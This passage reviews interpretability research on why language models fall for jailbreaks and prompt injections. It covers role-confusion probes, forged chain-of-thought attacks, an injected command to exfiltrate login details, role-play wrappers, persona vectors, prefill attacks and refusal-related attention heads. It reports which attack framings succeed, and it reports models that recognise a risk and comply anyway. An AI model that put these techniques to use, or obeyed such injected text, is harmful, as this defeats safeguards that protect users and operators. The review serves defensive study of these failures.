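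They therefore took 250 passages of web text unrelated to chatbots, each 1,024 tokens long, and wrapped every passage in the tags of each role in turn. A passage about a railway station, for example, would appear once as a system prompt, once as a user's message, once as tool output and so on. The probe can't identify the role from the passage's words, since they are the same every time, but the activations still differ because attention carries information from the opening tag to the tokens after it. Where one role's text would have come later in the sequence than another's, they added random filler to align the positions, so that the probe couldn't use position to identify the role either.

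For a token $t$ with activation $h_t$, the probe gives a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues call the one for chain of thought the token's CoTness:

$$\text{CoTness}(t) = P(\text{CoT} \mid h_t)$$

Userness, Toolness and Systemness are the corresponding probabilities for the other roles.

Ye and colleagues first applied the probes to a short conversation in which a user asks OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, against 3% for the user's text and 5% for the answers. The probe's training data included no conversations, so this was a good sign that it worked. They then removed all the tags, and the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, as if the user had typed all of it, the reasoning scored 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

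They repeated the test on four models, this time putting user messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags. An agent (a model that can call tools) faces the same situation when a web page contains a sentence that sounds like a user's command.

| Model | Userness under user tags | Userness under tool tags | Toolness under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
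| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The wrong tag lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 points. If the tag determined Userness, it would be close to zero under tool tags.

Style therefore moves activations in the same directions as tags do, but further. Ye and colleagues go beyond this finding when they write that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space" (the activations), because their probes might miss a separate trace of the tag that other parts of the model can use.

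For system prompts, position mattered more than the tag. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the very start of the input scored close to 100% Systemness, while a genuine system prompt that began at token 100 scored about 5%. Ye and colleagues also tried to predict whether the model would follow the system's instruction or the user's when the two conflicted. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On 160 prompts, the ratio of Systemness to Userness reached 0.74, while the number of tokens alone reached 0.59.

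### Forged reasoning

Ye and colleagues built an attack around this misreading to test whether it matters for safety. The user's message contains a harmful request and a passage that imitates the model's own reasoning and concludes that the rules permit an answer. They tested six OpenAI models from 2025 on the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. Plain requests succeeded at most 4% of the time. With the forged reasoning, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and between 17% and 52% of the time on three versions of GPT-5. It succeeded 74% to 92% of the time on three models from other developers. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the forgeries and judged the responses, but its judging is unlikely to explain differences this large.

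Ye and colleagues tested whether models weigh the forged argument on its merits by replacing the justifications with absurd ones, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt. The absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time on average, against 63% for plausible ones. Rewording the forgeries in ordinary prose that kept the argument cut success from 61% to 10%, with a sharp drop in every model.

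Partial rewordings, which they tested on gpt-oss-20b, had intermediate effects. Replacing a single two-word phrase typical of the model's reasoning lowered CoTness from 79% to 65% and success from 61% to 42%. Turning clipped fragments into full sentences lowered them to 42% and 26%, and a complete rewording to 20% and 10%. (The starting rate of 61% is hard to square with the more than 80% that Ye and colleagues report for the same model elsewhere, so these figures are best compared with one another.)

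However, the rewording changed more than the apparent speaker. The instructions also asked for less repetition, so the new versions may state their conclusion less insistently. They probably also look more like the invented policies and excuses that users have long tried on chatbots, which developers train models to resist. Users write messages in the style of private reasoning much more rarely, so the models may have failed on them because safety training had never covered that style, regardless of who the speaker seemed to be. The partial rewordings don't settle this, because each change that made the text less like private reasoning also made it more like text the models had seen before.

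### Confusion as a predictor of success

Ye and colleagues next tested whether they could use the probes to predict which attacks would work before the model started writing. They measured the CoTness of the forged text in 626 attempts, an original and a reworded forgery for each of the 313 requests, and grouped the attempts by CoTness. In the group with the lowest CoTness, 9% of attempts succeeded, compared with 90% in the group with the highest. This is weaker evidence than it looks because rewording had lowered both average CoTness, from 79% to 29%, and the success rate. Success would therefore rise steeply with CoTness in the pooled data even if CoTness didn't predict success among the originals or among the reworded versions.

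Their experiment with agents is more convincing, because only the text around the malicious command varied. They asked gpt-oss-20b to summarize a Wikipedia page containing a hidden command to send a file of login details to an outside server. They placed this command in 212 templates. Some stated that the command came from the user or from a tool, others imitated the chat formats of other models, and others added irrelevant text. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Templates that attributed the command to the user were 24% of the total but made up the entire top 5% by Userness. A plain statement about who was speaking therefore shifted the activations much as a real tag would.

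Such templates might simply be better attacks for some unrelated reason. To check, Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of success:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,D_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,D_{\text{tool}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success, $U$ is Userness on a scale from 0 to 1, and each $D$ is 1 if the template declares that role and 0 otherwise. Userness predicts success even among templates that declare the same role. An increase of 0.1 in Userness multiplies the odds of success by $e^{0.601} \approx 1.8$, enough to raise a success rate of 20% to about 31%. But these templates also differ in format, which could affect Userness and success independently.

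### Changing the role inside the model

In all of these experiments, Ye and colleagues changed the model's input text and did not intervene on its activations, so they could not show directly that the perceived role causes the behaviour.

In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) steered the perceived role during prompt injections in two of the models from the tool-tag test. Steering along the axis between user text and tool text changed how often injected commands succeeded in gpt-oss-20b, but steering of comparable strength had no such effect in Qwen3-30B. Probes also showed that successful attacks on gpt-oss-20b had higher Userness than blocked ones at all twelve layers examined. Userness did not predict success in Qwen3-30B, even though user-style text under a tool tag had registered as 76% user in that model too. Evidently, a model can misidentify the speaker without that error determining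 its behavior.

A direction based on behaviour worked in both models. Russinovich compared injected commands that a model followed with ones it resisted, and subtracted the difference from every token of tool output. This cut attack success rates across five open models from 21–100% to 0–17%. The direction overlaps substantially with the role axis in gpt-oss-20b but is separate from it in Qwen3-30B. It seems to represent whether to act on the text more than whether the user wrote it.

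Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, report a causal effect that is harder to interpret. Their role direction separates commands that the user wants the model to carry out from the same commands given as material to summarize, so it concerns a command's status in the task rather than its tag. In Qwen2.5-7B, they paired requests that needed a weather tool with requests that needed a calculator, and copied only the position along this direction from one run to the other. In layers 18 to 22, this changed the choice of tool in 82% to 98% of pairs, while copying everything else changed it in 4% to 7%.

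But both requests in each pair are genuine instructions. A direction that represented only the difference between instructions and data should have nearly the same value for both, so copying it should change little. Yu and colleagues' direction probably also carries information about which action the model is about to take.

Neither experiment involves the reasoning role, which the explanation of jailbreaks depends on. A direct test would be to lower the CoTness of forged reasoning inside the model, without changing the prompt, and check whether the model refuses again.

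### Perceiving a role and obeying it

Yu and colleagues used probes to show that models can represent a command's status well. They gave models the same commands with and without quotation marks, and reversed which status went with quotation marks between training and testing, so that a probe relying on punctuation would fail. The probes still achieved an AUROC of 0.924 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.918 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen, a probe could detect a command's status in layers where copying the direction did not yet change any decision.

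*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) describes a similar gap in Qwen3-4B, which played a company's customer service agent while some queries were designed to make it break character. A probe could detect from the early layers whether a query contained an attack, but interventions before layer 19 had almost no effect on compliance.

Models can also recognize an attack and fail to defend against it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites a test of Qwen3-8B by Dong and colleagues. The test covered 634 turns in which the input contained an injected command and a probe showed that the model had registered it. In 47% of them, the model explicitly acknowledged the risk but took no defensive action.

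This evidence shows that perceiving roles correctly would not be enough, because some failures happen after the model has registered that something is wrong. It doesn't refute Ye and colleagues, since a model may recognize a suspicious command by its wording and still misread its source. They distinguish perceiving a role from memorizing what attacks look like, and argue that current defences rely on memorization.

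Russinovich studied injections that leave an agent's intended action in place but alter a detail of it, such as the recipient of a message. Probes on the injected text could not predict whether the attack would work (AUROC 0.527). The model first quoted the attacker's sentence in its reasoning and then adopted it. Probes could predict the outcome (AUROC 0.82 to 0.90) only as the model wrote the altered detail. By then, the attacker's instruction had become part of the model's own reasoning and was correctly tagged as such.

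### Newer probes on Qwen and Gemma

In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey rebuilt the role probes for two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. They trained the probes much as Ye and colleagues had, on web documents under different tags. Each test prompt was a user message containing a trusted task and a block of external content. They measured the Systemness of that content, or how much it resembled a system prompt, whereas Ye and colleagues had measured the Userness of commands in tool output.

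For each model, they compared 2,000 attacks with 1,000 harmless prompts in the same format:

| Model | AUROC, successful attacks against harmless prompts | AUROC, failed attacks against harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.802 | 0.757 |

An score of 0.822 means that a random successful attack on Qwen has an 82.2% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless prompt. None of the four figures measures how well Systemness separates successful attacks from failed ones, but the gap between the columns suggests that Systemness separates them somewhat on Qwen and barely on Gemma, where the gap is 0.046 with a margin of error of 0.023.

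Even the small gap on Gemma may come from how Gupta and Tembey assembled the attacks. To get more successes, they replaced some failed attacks with successful versions that included an added sentence telling the model to treat the embedded instruction as the controlling request. That claim of authority alone may well raise the Systemness score. These strengthened versions make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen, so they can hardly explain the larger gap on Qwen. Position is another possible confound, since Systemness fell steeply with position in gpt-oss-20b.

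A measure of attention did better than the role probes. It compares how much attention the end of the prompt gives to the external content and to the trusted task, and it separated successful attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.949 on Qwen and 0.887 on Gemma. A detector trained only to detect injections reached 0.637 for successful attacks on Qwen and 0.898 for failed ones. Models seem to resist the attacks that are easiest to recognize. Gupta and Tembey's results extend the association between perceived role and attack success to newer models and to another trusted role, but they did not intervene on the activations, so their results add no evidence about whether perceived role causes attacks to succeed.

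### Making the boundaries hold

Training can greatly reduce the success of prompt injection. Russinovich tested SecAlign, a form of preference tuning against injected instructions, on gpt-oss-20b. Attacks in two test sets succeeded 70% and 65% of the time without SecAlign, but none of 161 succeeded with it. An automated attacker that could search for better wording succeeded in 1 of 18 cases, compared with all 18 on the unprotected model. However, the attacker used kinds of wording that were already in SecAlign's training data, so the model may have learned to respect the boundary between instructions and data, or only to recognize those kinds of attack.

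The model may also have learned to skip suspicious text. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that most benchmarks can't detect this. A model asked to translate an email that contains a command should translate the command too. If it leaves the command out, it has resisted the attack but has not treated the text as data. The paper's benchmark therefore distinguishes between executing the embedded text, processing it and ignoring it.

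Some researchers have changed how the model represents its input. Zeng and colleagues describe Instructional Segment Embedding, which adds a learned vector to every token to mark its role. Russinovich describes ASIDE, which rotates the vectors of data tokens into a separate subspace. An attacker can't forge either signal by choosing different words, though style could still outweigh the signal in later layers. Role probes could show whether it does, and Ye and colleagues suggest using them to evaluate defences.

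Zeng and colleagues' own method needs no training. Software marks which part of the prompt is privileged. The method then finds the attention heads where the conflicting part has more influence on the first word of the answer, and in those heads it strengthens the privileged part and weakens the other. With this change, the models followed the system instruction in 70% to 92% of cases. They had therefore given the instruction too little weight rather than lost it. The result doesn't show whether the models could have identified the privileged part themselves, because the method supplies that information.

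### Attacks in which nobody poses as someone else

Role confusion can explain attacks that imitate a system prompt, an earlier answer or the model's reasoning. It can also explain attacks that hide commands in web pages and emails. Ye and colleagues restrict their claim to these kinds of attack. A harmful request in cipher or verse still comes from the user, as does an argument for why the model should help. In role-play, the user openly asks the model to take on a character. An attacker who can write the opening of the model's answer doesn't need to imitate anyone, because the text already carries the assistant's tag.

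The explanation also doesn't cover some prompt injections. If a user tells an agent to follow the instructions in a document, the agent obeys the user by following them. Russinovich puts 36 of the 180 cases in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, in this category. On gpt-oss-20b, every AgentDojo attack that got past either SecAlign or Russinovich's own defence was of this type.

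## Personas and fictional settings

In a role-play jailbreak, the user asks the model to play a character or write a story, and puts the harmful request inside it. Attackers usually say this works because a model in character follows the character's rules instead of its own. P19 gives a version of this theory, advising attackers to introduce the character first and give it commands afterwards.

This explanation mixes two claims. Fiction may hide the harm, so that the model treats a question about explosives in a spy story as a question about the story. Or the model may recognize the harm as usual but not refuse because it is playing a character. The harmfulness signal at the request should fall in the first case but stay high in the second, where only the refusal signal should weaken.

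### Four professional settings

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), Chowdhury, Chang and Li measured both signals in four open models from three families (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B). They took 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark and 400 from HarmBench, and for each they wrote by hand a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They then put both versions into four wrapper templates: an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise and a historical case study. Each wrapper gives the model a job, describes a scenario and ends with instructions about the task and the format, but leaves the harmful request in plain words.

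The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests without a wrapper, depending on the model and benchmark, and between 0% and 10.4% with one, averaged over the four wrappers. The plain prompts for Llama and Qwen included a short standard system message that the wrapped prompts lacked, which could account for some of the difference. Gemma had no system message in either condition, and its refusal rate on AdvBench still fell from 52.7% to 4.2%.

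The characters in these wrappers are analysts, an army officer and a security tester. Many jailbreakers prefer amoral characters who recognize no rules, but none of the wrappers includes one.

### Harmfulness retention and refusal transfer

Chowdhury and colleagues took the requests that a model had refused in plain form and sorted them by whether it still refused them inside the wrapper. For each group, they averaged the activations for the harmful requests and subtracted the average for the harmless counterparts. Call this difference $r$ without the wrapper and $\delta$ with it. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their projection score is

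$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^{2}}$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors component by component and adding up the results. A score near 1 means that harmful and harmless requests differ as much along the original direction as they did without the wrapper. A score near 0 means that this difference has almost gone.

Harmfulness retention is the score over the request's tokens, and refusal transfer is the score over the template tokens that open the assistant's turn. Suppose $r$ is (3, 4) in both places, so $\lVert r\rVert^2$ is 25. If $\delta$ is (4, 2) over the request's tokens, harmfulness retention is (4 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 25 = 0.8. If $\delta$ is (1, 0) over the template tokens, refusal transfer is (1 × 3 + 0 × 4) / 25 = 0.12.

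The scores on AdvBench, averaged over the last quarter of the layers, came out close to these invented ones:

| Model | Harmfulness retention, refusal lost | Refusal transfer, refusal lost | Refusal transfer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.803 | 0.141 | 0.297 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.802 | 0.114 | 0.263 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.746 | 0.094 | 0.303 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.756 | 0.067 | no such requests |

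The pattern was the same on HarmBench, where retention was between 0.79 and 0.88 and transfer was between 0.09 and 0.25 for requests the model stopped refusing. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation. The difference between harmful and harmless requests stays strong at the request but is weak where the answer begins, and it is weakest there when the model stops refusing.

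A low score can mean that the difference has shrunk or that it now points in another direction. In the invented example, (1, 0) is a fifth as long as (3, 4) and also points in a different direction. On AdvBench, the difference measured where the answer begins shrank to between 17% and 29% of its original length in the four models, compared with 88% to 99% at the request. It also changed direction, but the shrinkage was more consistently related to whether the models refused. In all 20 combinations of model, benchmark and wrapper that allowed a comparison, the difference had shrunk more for requests the model stopped refusing than for those it still refused.

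The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-70B, where the security exercise raised the rate of harmful answers from 2.5% to 34.2%. Reasoning before answering gave Qwen3 little protection. On a subset of AdvBench, Qwen3 gave harmful answers to 97.4% of the wrapped requests without reasoning and 91.1% with it.

### Does the model still see the harm?

The second claim predicts the high retention at the request, but part of that retention was inevitable. The wrapper's closing instructions come after the request, so they could not have changed the activations there. The character and much of the scenario come before the request, so they could have changed them. The harmful and harmless versions also differ in a few words. Those words are the same with and without the wrapper, so some of the difference would survive even if the model no longer represented the request as harmful.

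A model's written reasoning gives more direct evidence. *Knowing-but-Doing* (Qin and colleagues, 2026), a study of role-play jailbreaks cited by Chowdhury and colleagues, found that models can comply with harmful requests even when their reasoning acknowledges the safety risks. A model that describes the danger and then helps has not mistaken the request for an innocent one. Written reasoning can be unreliable evidence of what drives a model's behaviour, but here it supports the same conclusion as the activations.

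The evidence therefore favours the second claim over the first, at least for plainly worded harmful requests. It doesn't show that the character itself prevents the refusal. A model might detect the harm but still treat the request as permitted, since a military analyst plausibly needs to know how an attack works. The wrapper would then serve as a justification, and the role would matter only because it makes that justification believable.

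### Character, scenario and closing instructions

To find out which part of a wrapper does the work, Chowdhury and colleagues split each one into the character, the scenario and the closing instructions, and tested all eight combinations. These are the averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 over both benchmarks and all four wrappers:

| Parts included | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
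| Character | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Character and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Character and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

A character on its own raised the share of harmful answers by less than 4 percentage points. Without a character, the scenario and closing instructions together produced more than three quarters of the full wrapper's effect. These results weaken the idea that jailbreaks work because the model takes on a different persona.

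The character still matters in combination with other parts of the prompt, even though each part looks harmless when tested alone. Adding it to the scenario raised harmful answers by 31.2 points, but adding it when the closing instructions were also present raised them by only 14.4. The parts seem to substitute for each other to some degree, so the effect of each depends on which others are present.

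These figures depend on an automated judge, which marked 9,302 of 58,496 responses as uncertain in the version of the experiment that included Qwen3. In that version, adding the character to the other two parts raised harmful answers by 12.4 points. If the judge had erred in the worst possible way on the uncertain and unclassified responses, the character's effect could be zero or negative. Adding the scenario to the closing instructions, or the closing instructions to the scenario, would still raise harmful answers.

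### Restoring refusal inside the role-play

If the weakened signal causes the model to answer, strengthening it should bring refusal back. Chowdhury and colleagues left the wrapped prompt unchanged and added the missing difference, $r - \delta$, to the activations at the start of the assistant's turn, in one layer at a time. At the best settings, Llama again refused every request it had stopped refusing, in all four wrappers and on both benchmarks. Qwen2.5 again refused between 71% and 100% of theirs, and Gemma between 76% and 100%. Subtracting the difference from the activations for plain harmful requests stopped up to 96.8% of refusals.

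The repair failed in some settings. In Qwen3, refusals on AdvBench rose by 99.2 points for the security exercise but by only 0.2 for the military briefing. The successful results also somewhat overstate the repair's effect, because the researchers tested the edits on the same requests they used to compute them and report the best result from many layers and strengths.

Tests on separate requests had mixed results. Chowdhury and colleagues used prompts with a scenario and closing instructions but no character, and removed the average change that the scenario made to the activations. Harmful answers fell by 13.2 to 71.7 percentage points, depending on the model, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 87.4 points in Gemma and 33.5 points in Llama. Much of the edit's effect was evidently to make the models more likely to refuse any request.

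A narrower edit in Llama avoided that problem. The researchers replaced the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 with the outputs those heads produced without the scenario. The rate of harmful answers fell by 56.2 percentage points, and the rate of refusals of harmless requests changed by at most 0.4 points. However, even before the edit, Llama gave useful help on only 14.3% of harmless requests in this scenario, so there was little good behaviour to damage. The heads seemed at first to distinguish requests for instructions from requests for analysis, but copying their outputs between two differently worded requests for analysis also changed the number of harmful answers, so it is unclear what they respond to.

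*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that a role-play wrapper moves activations along a persona direction distinct from the refusal direction. In Falcon-Mamba, a language model built without attention, the attack still succeeded 79.5% of the time when only the persona direction was suppressed. Strengthening refusal alone lowered the success rate to 38.0%, and doing both lowered it to 17.5%. In Mistral-7B, an ordinary transformer, doing both lowered it only from 86.0% to 51.0%. Suppressing the persona does not by itself make these models refuse, but it does help once refusal has been strengthened.

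### The assistant as a character

Another line of research starts from the idea that a chat model is always playing a character. Pretraining exposes it to many kinds of speaker, and post-training teaches it to play one of them, the helpful assistant. On this view, a persona jailbreak replaces the assistant with another character.

Researchers study such characters with persona vectors, a method from Chen and colleagues (2025). The method needs only a plain-language description of a trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). To get a vector for "evil", for example, *Steering at the Source* (2026) pairs system prompts for malicious answers with system prompts for ethical, helpful ones. The vector is a difference in means, like the refusal direction, and researchers can use it to strengthen, weaken or measure the trait.

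In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles, from consultant and teacher to ghost and jester, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. They averaged the activations for each role and found the direction along which the averages differed most. In all three models, roles such as evaluator and consultant lay at one end of this direction, and roles such as bard, trickster and ghost lay at the other. The ordinary assistant also lay at the consultant end, almost at the extreme.

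Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the ordinary assistant minus the average for all the roles the model had fully adopted. Part of the axis already exists in base models, which haven't been trained to be assistants. When Lu and colleagues steered base models along it, the models increasingly described themselves as therapists or consultants.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) built a persona vector for the assistant and found that its cosine similarity with the axis was 0.831. Some of this similarity comes from the method, which took its comparison roles from the far end of the axis. The vector was about half as long in languages with little training text as in languages with plenty, which suggests that the assistant is a less distinct character in the former.

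### Does leaving the assistant character cause harmful answers?

Lu and colleagues tested 1,100 combinations of a persona prompt and a harmful question, covering 44 kinds of harm. Unlike Chowdhury and colleagues' professionals, many of these characters endorse the harm, such as an extremist who promotes violence. The models gave harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when asked the questions without a persona. Steering the models towards the assistant end of the axis reduced harmful responses significantly, and steering them away increased harmful responses slightly.

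However, the steered models seldom refused. They usually stayed on topic and gave a harmless answer. The extremist persona, for example, recommended boycotts instead of sabotage. If the persona explanation were right, refusals should have returned, but it was mostly the assistant's harmlessness that did. This suggests that the axis affects what kind of answer the model gives more than whether it answers.

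A second experiment put the role and the harmful request in separate turns. The model first answered an unrelated question while playing one of the 275 roles, then received a harmful question. The further its first answer was from the assistant character, the more often it responded harmfully to the second question. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The kind of character also matters, since angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers when playing a demon. Leaving the assistant character seems to make harmful behaviour possible but does not determine whether it occurs.

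Roles can make a model safer. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) gave models roles such as mother or judge and had role-based critics revise their answers. Unsafe outputs from DeepSeek-V3 on a jailbreak benchmark fell from 81.4% to 3.6%. The critics may account for much of the reduction, but playing a role clearly doesn't by itself make a model unsafe.

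To test whether distance from the assistant is a cause, Lu and colleagues prevented it. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum $\tau$ for how far an activation $h$ must extend along the axis $v$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

With $v$ = (0.6, 0.8) and a minimum of $\tau$ = 5, the activation (1, 3) extends 3 along the axis. The method adds 2 times $v$, giving (2.2, 4.6), which extends 5. It leaves any activation that already reaches 5 unchanged. Capping 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama cut harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of knowledge, arithmetic, following instructions and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum partly by how well they worked on these jailbreaks, so new attacks might succeed more often.

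Drift from the assistant character is therefore a cause of harmful compliance in these models, but not the only one, since about 40% of the harmful responses remained with the cap in place.

Two other studies strengthened a persona inside the model. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) steered Llama towards a compliant persona, and refusals on 313 harmful prompts fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction changed nothing. The removal partly undoes the researchers' own edit, but it does show that the persona signal has to persist into the later layers to suppress refusal. It doesn't show that a role-play prompt produces the same signal.

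*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) combined an evil-persona system prompt with steering. The prompt alone produced no compliance with the most harmful requests, because the model refused to play the part. When the researchers added a direction that strengthens whichever persona is active, compliance rose to 95%. They conclude that the change in persona caused the change in safety. But the same steering produced 45% compliance under the ordinary assistant persona, whose answers showed no sign of becoming evil, so some of the effect must have come from weakening refusal directly.

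### The Waluigi effect

The best-known theory of personas to come from internet forums holds that the helpful assistant has an evil counterpart. It is called the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's scheming counterpart in Nintendo's games. According to Know Your Meme's *Waluigi Effect*, the Twitter user @repligate used the phrase in February 2023 and described DAN, a popular jailbreak persona, as ChatGPT's shadow self. In March, Cleo Nardo developed the idea in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* on the forum LessWrong and predicted that some readers would find it "folklorish".

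The Waluigi effect is the claim that training a model to have a good property can make the opposite property easier to bring out. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a later forum post, restates two of the arguments for it. One is that a stated rule in ordinary text suggests that someone will break it, so a model trained on such text may expect an assistant with rules to break them. The other is that a trait such as kindness is complicated to define, but once a model has the concept, specifying its opposite takes very little extra information. The forum's wiki entry, *Waluigi Effect*, also cites the many stories in which a character turns out to have been evil all along, and it counts most chatbot jailbreaks as examples of the effect.

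The argument about opposites fits what researchers know about directions, which they can subtract as easily as add. But this is true of any direction, including those that safety training did not help create. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a mathematical account of how the effect could arise, but this account is not evidence that it does.

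Experiments offer little sign that the assistant has a hostile counterpart that is easy to bring out. When Lu and colleagues steered Llama and Gemma as far as they could from the assistant, the models became mystical and theatrical rather than hostile. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how well models portray characters across the moral range and found that they played villains worse than heroes and had particular trouble with deceit and manipulation. The evil persona also would not comply until researchers steered it. These results do not rule out the central claim that safety training makes the hostile character easier to produce. Testing that claim would require comparing a model's responses to the same persona prompts before and after safety training.

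Nardo also conjectured that these hostile characters are attractors, states that a model tends to enter and not leave. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. In the last two kinds, the models drifted away from the assistant even though nobody was attempting a jailbreak. But their position on the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message, which explained 53% to 77% of the variation, and much less on their position a turn earlier. A strong attractor should have kept them in place. However, these conversations contained few openly hostile characters, which might persist more than mystical ones do.

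## Openings and patterns that the model continues

An attacker can supply the first words of the model's answer, or a long run of earlier answers, for the model to continue. These attacks need no character or story. The usual explanation is competing objectives, Wei and colleagues' hypothesis that training to continue text and follow instructions can outweigh training to refuse. If it is right, some parts of the model should promote continuing and others refusing, and strengthening or weakening either should affect whether the model refuses.

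### Writing the start of the answer

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's own answer, usually a few words that agree to help. If the attacker fixes the first $k$ tokens, the model's own writing starts with

$$y_{k+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x,\ \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

where $x$ is the request and $\hat{y}_{1:k}$ is the opening. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, and some companies allow it through their programming interfaces.

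Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 23 kinds of opening on 50 models, using 179 requests that mostly concerned weapons of mass destruction. They generated five versions of each kind for every request and counted an attack as successful only if two automated judges both rated the answer as strong help. For nearly all the large recent models, at least one of the 115 openings produced a harmful answer to almost every request. For the most resistant of these models, Qwen3-Next Thinking, at least one opening worked for 75% of requests. Repeated attempts account for some of this success, since DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests when each was tried 115 times without any opening. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

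The attack's success depended heavily on the content of the opening. Averaged over six recent models, a general promise to help worked for 19.6% of requests, a promise that named the topic worked for 47.1%, and the best kind of opening, which imitated messages from the system, worked for 73.7%. If the attack worked by getting the model to commit itself to helping, a general promise should work nearly as well as the other openings. But a general promise may also have done worse because it is a complete sentence, after which the model can easily start a new one and refuse.

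Models can sometimes refuse even after an attacker has written the start of their output. When Struppek and colleagues put such an opening into the reasoning of GPT-OSS 120B, the attack worked for only 25% of requests, because the model usually went on to explain why the rules forbade an answer. When they skipped the reasoning stage, it worked for at least 99%. An opening that imitated the model's own safety analysis and declared the request safe succeeded 92.2% of the time, much like the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues placed in the user's message. Some developers now train models to refuse partway through a response. The method in *INSEP* (2026), for example, trains a model to refuse after agreeable openings drawn at random from a pool of 86.

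### Heads that continue and heads that refuse

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked inside Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the sources of two tendencies, to continue text and to refuse. They followed a harmful request with a cue that begins a step-by-step answer. In the control version, the cue is inside the user's turn. In the attack version, it comes just after the marker that ends the turn, so the model's answer already begins with it. The attack version succeeded far more often, even though the words were the same.

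Deng and colleagues compared the two versions one attention head at a time. Heads are the parallel units that make up a layer's attention step. The researchers copied a single head's output from one run into the other and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The formula they print would give its highest score to a head with no effect, so either the formula or their description of the copying must contain an error. A small number of heads stood out, mostly in the middle and late layers. The researchers then set the output of each of the top ten to zero during the attack. They called a head a safety head if the attack succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if the attack succeeded less often.

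For Llama, they also removed or amplified several heads together. These are the attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests:

| Change to the model | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| Three safety heads removed | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| Three continuation heads removed | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Three random heads removed | 15.6% | 25.0% | 58.0% |
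| Three safety heads amplified fivefold | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Three continuation heads amplified fivefold | 64.2% | 63.0% | 92.0% |

Removing the heads partly repeats the test used to label them, so the results were almost certain in advance. Amplifying them is more informative because it shows that a few heads can change the outcome in either direction, although a head at five times its normal strength may do things that it never does in ordinary use. The competing-goals explanation also predicts that refusal should return when researchers remove the components that push towards answering. When they removed three continuation heads, 70% to 77% of the successful attacks still worked, so these heads account for only a modest part of the attack's success.

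Deng and colleagues did not test whether the continuation heads help the model continue harmless text, so the name is a guess about what they do. The heads might help predict text in general, or they might only weaken refusal.

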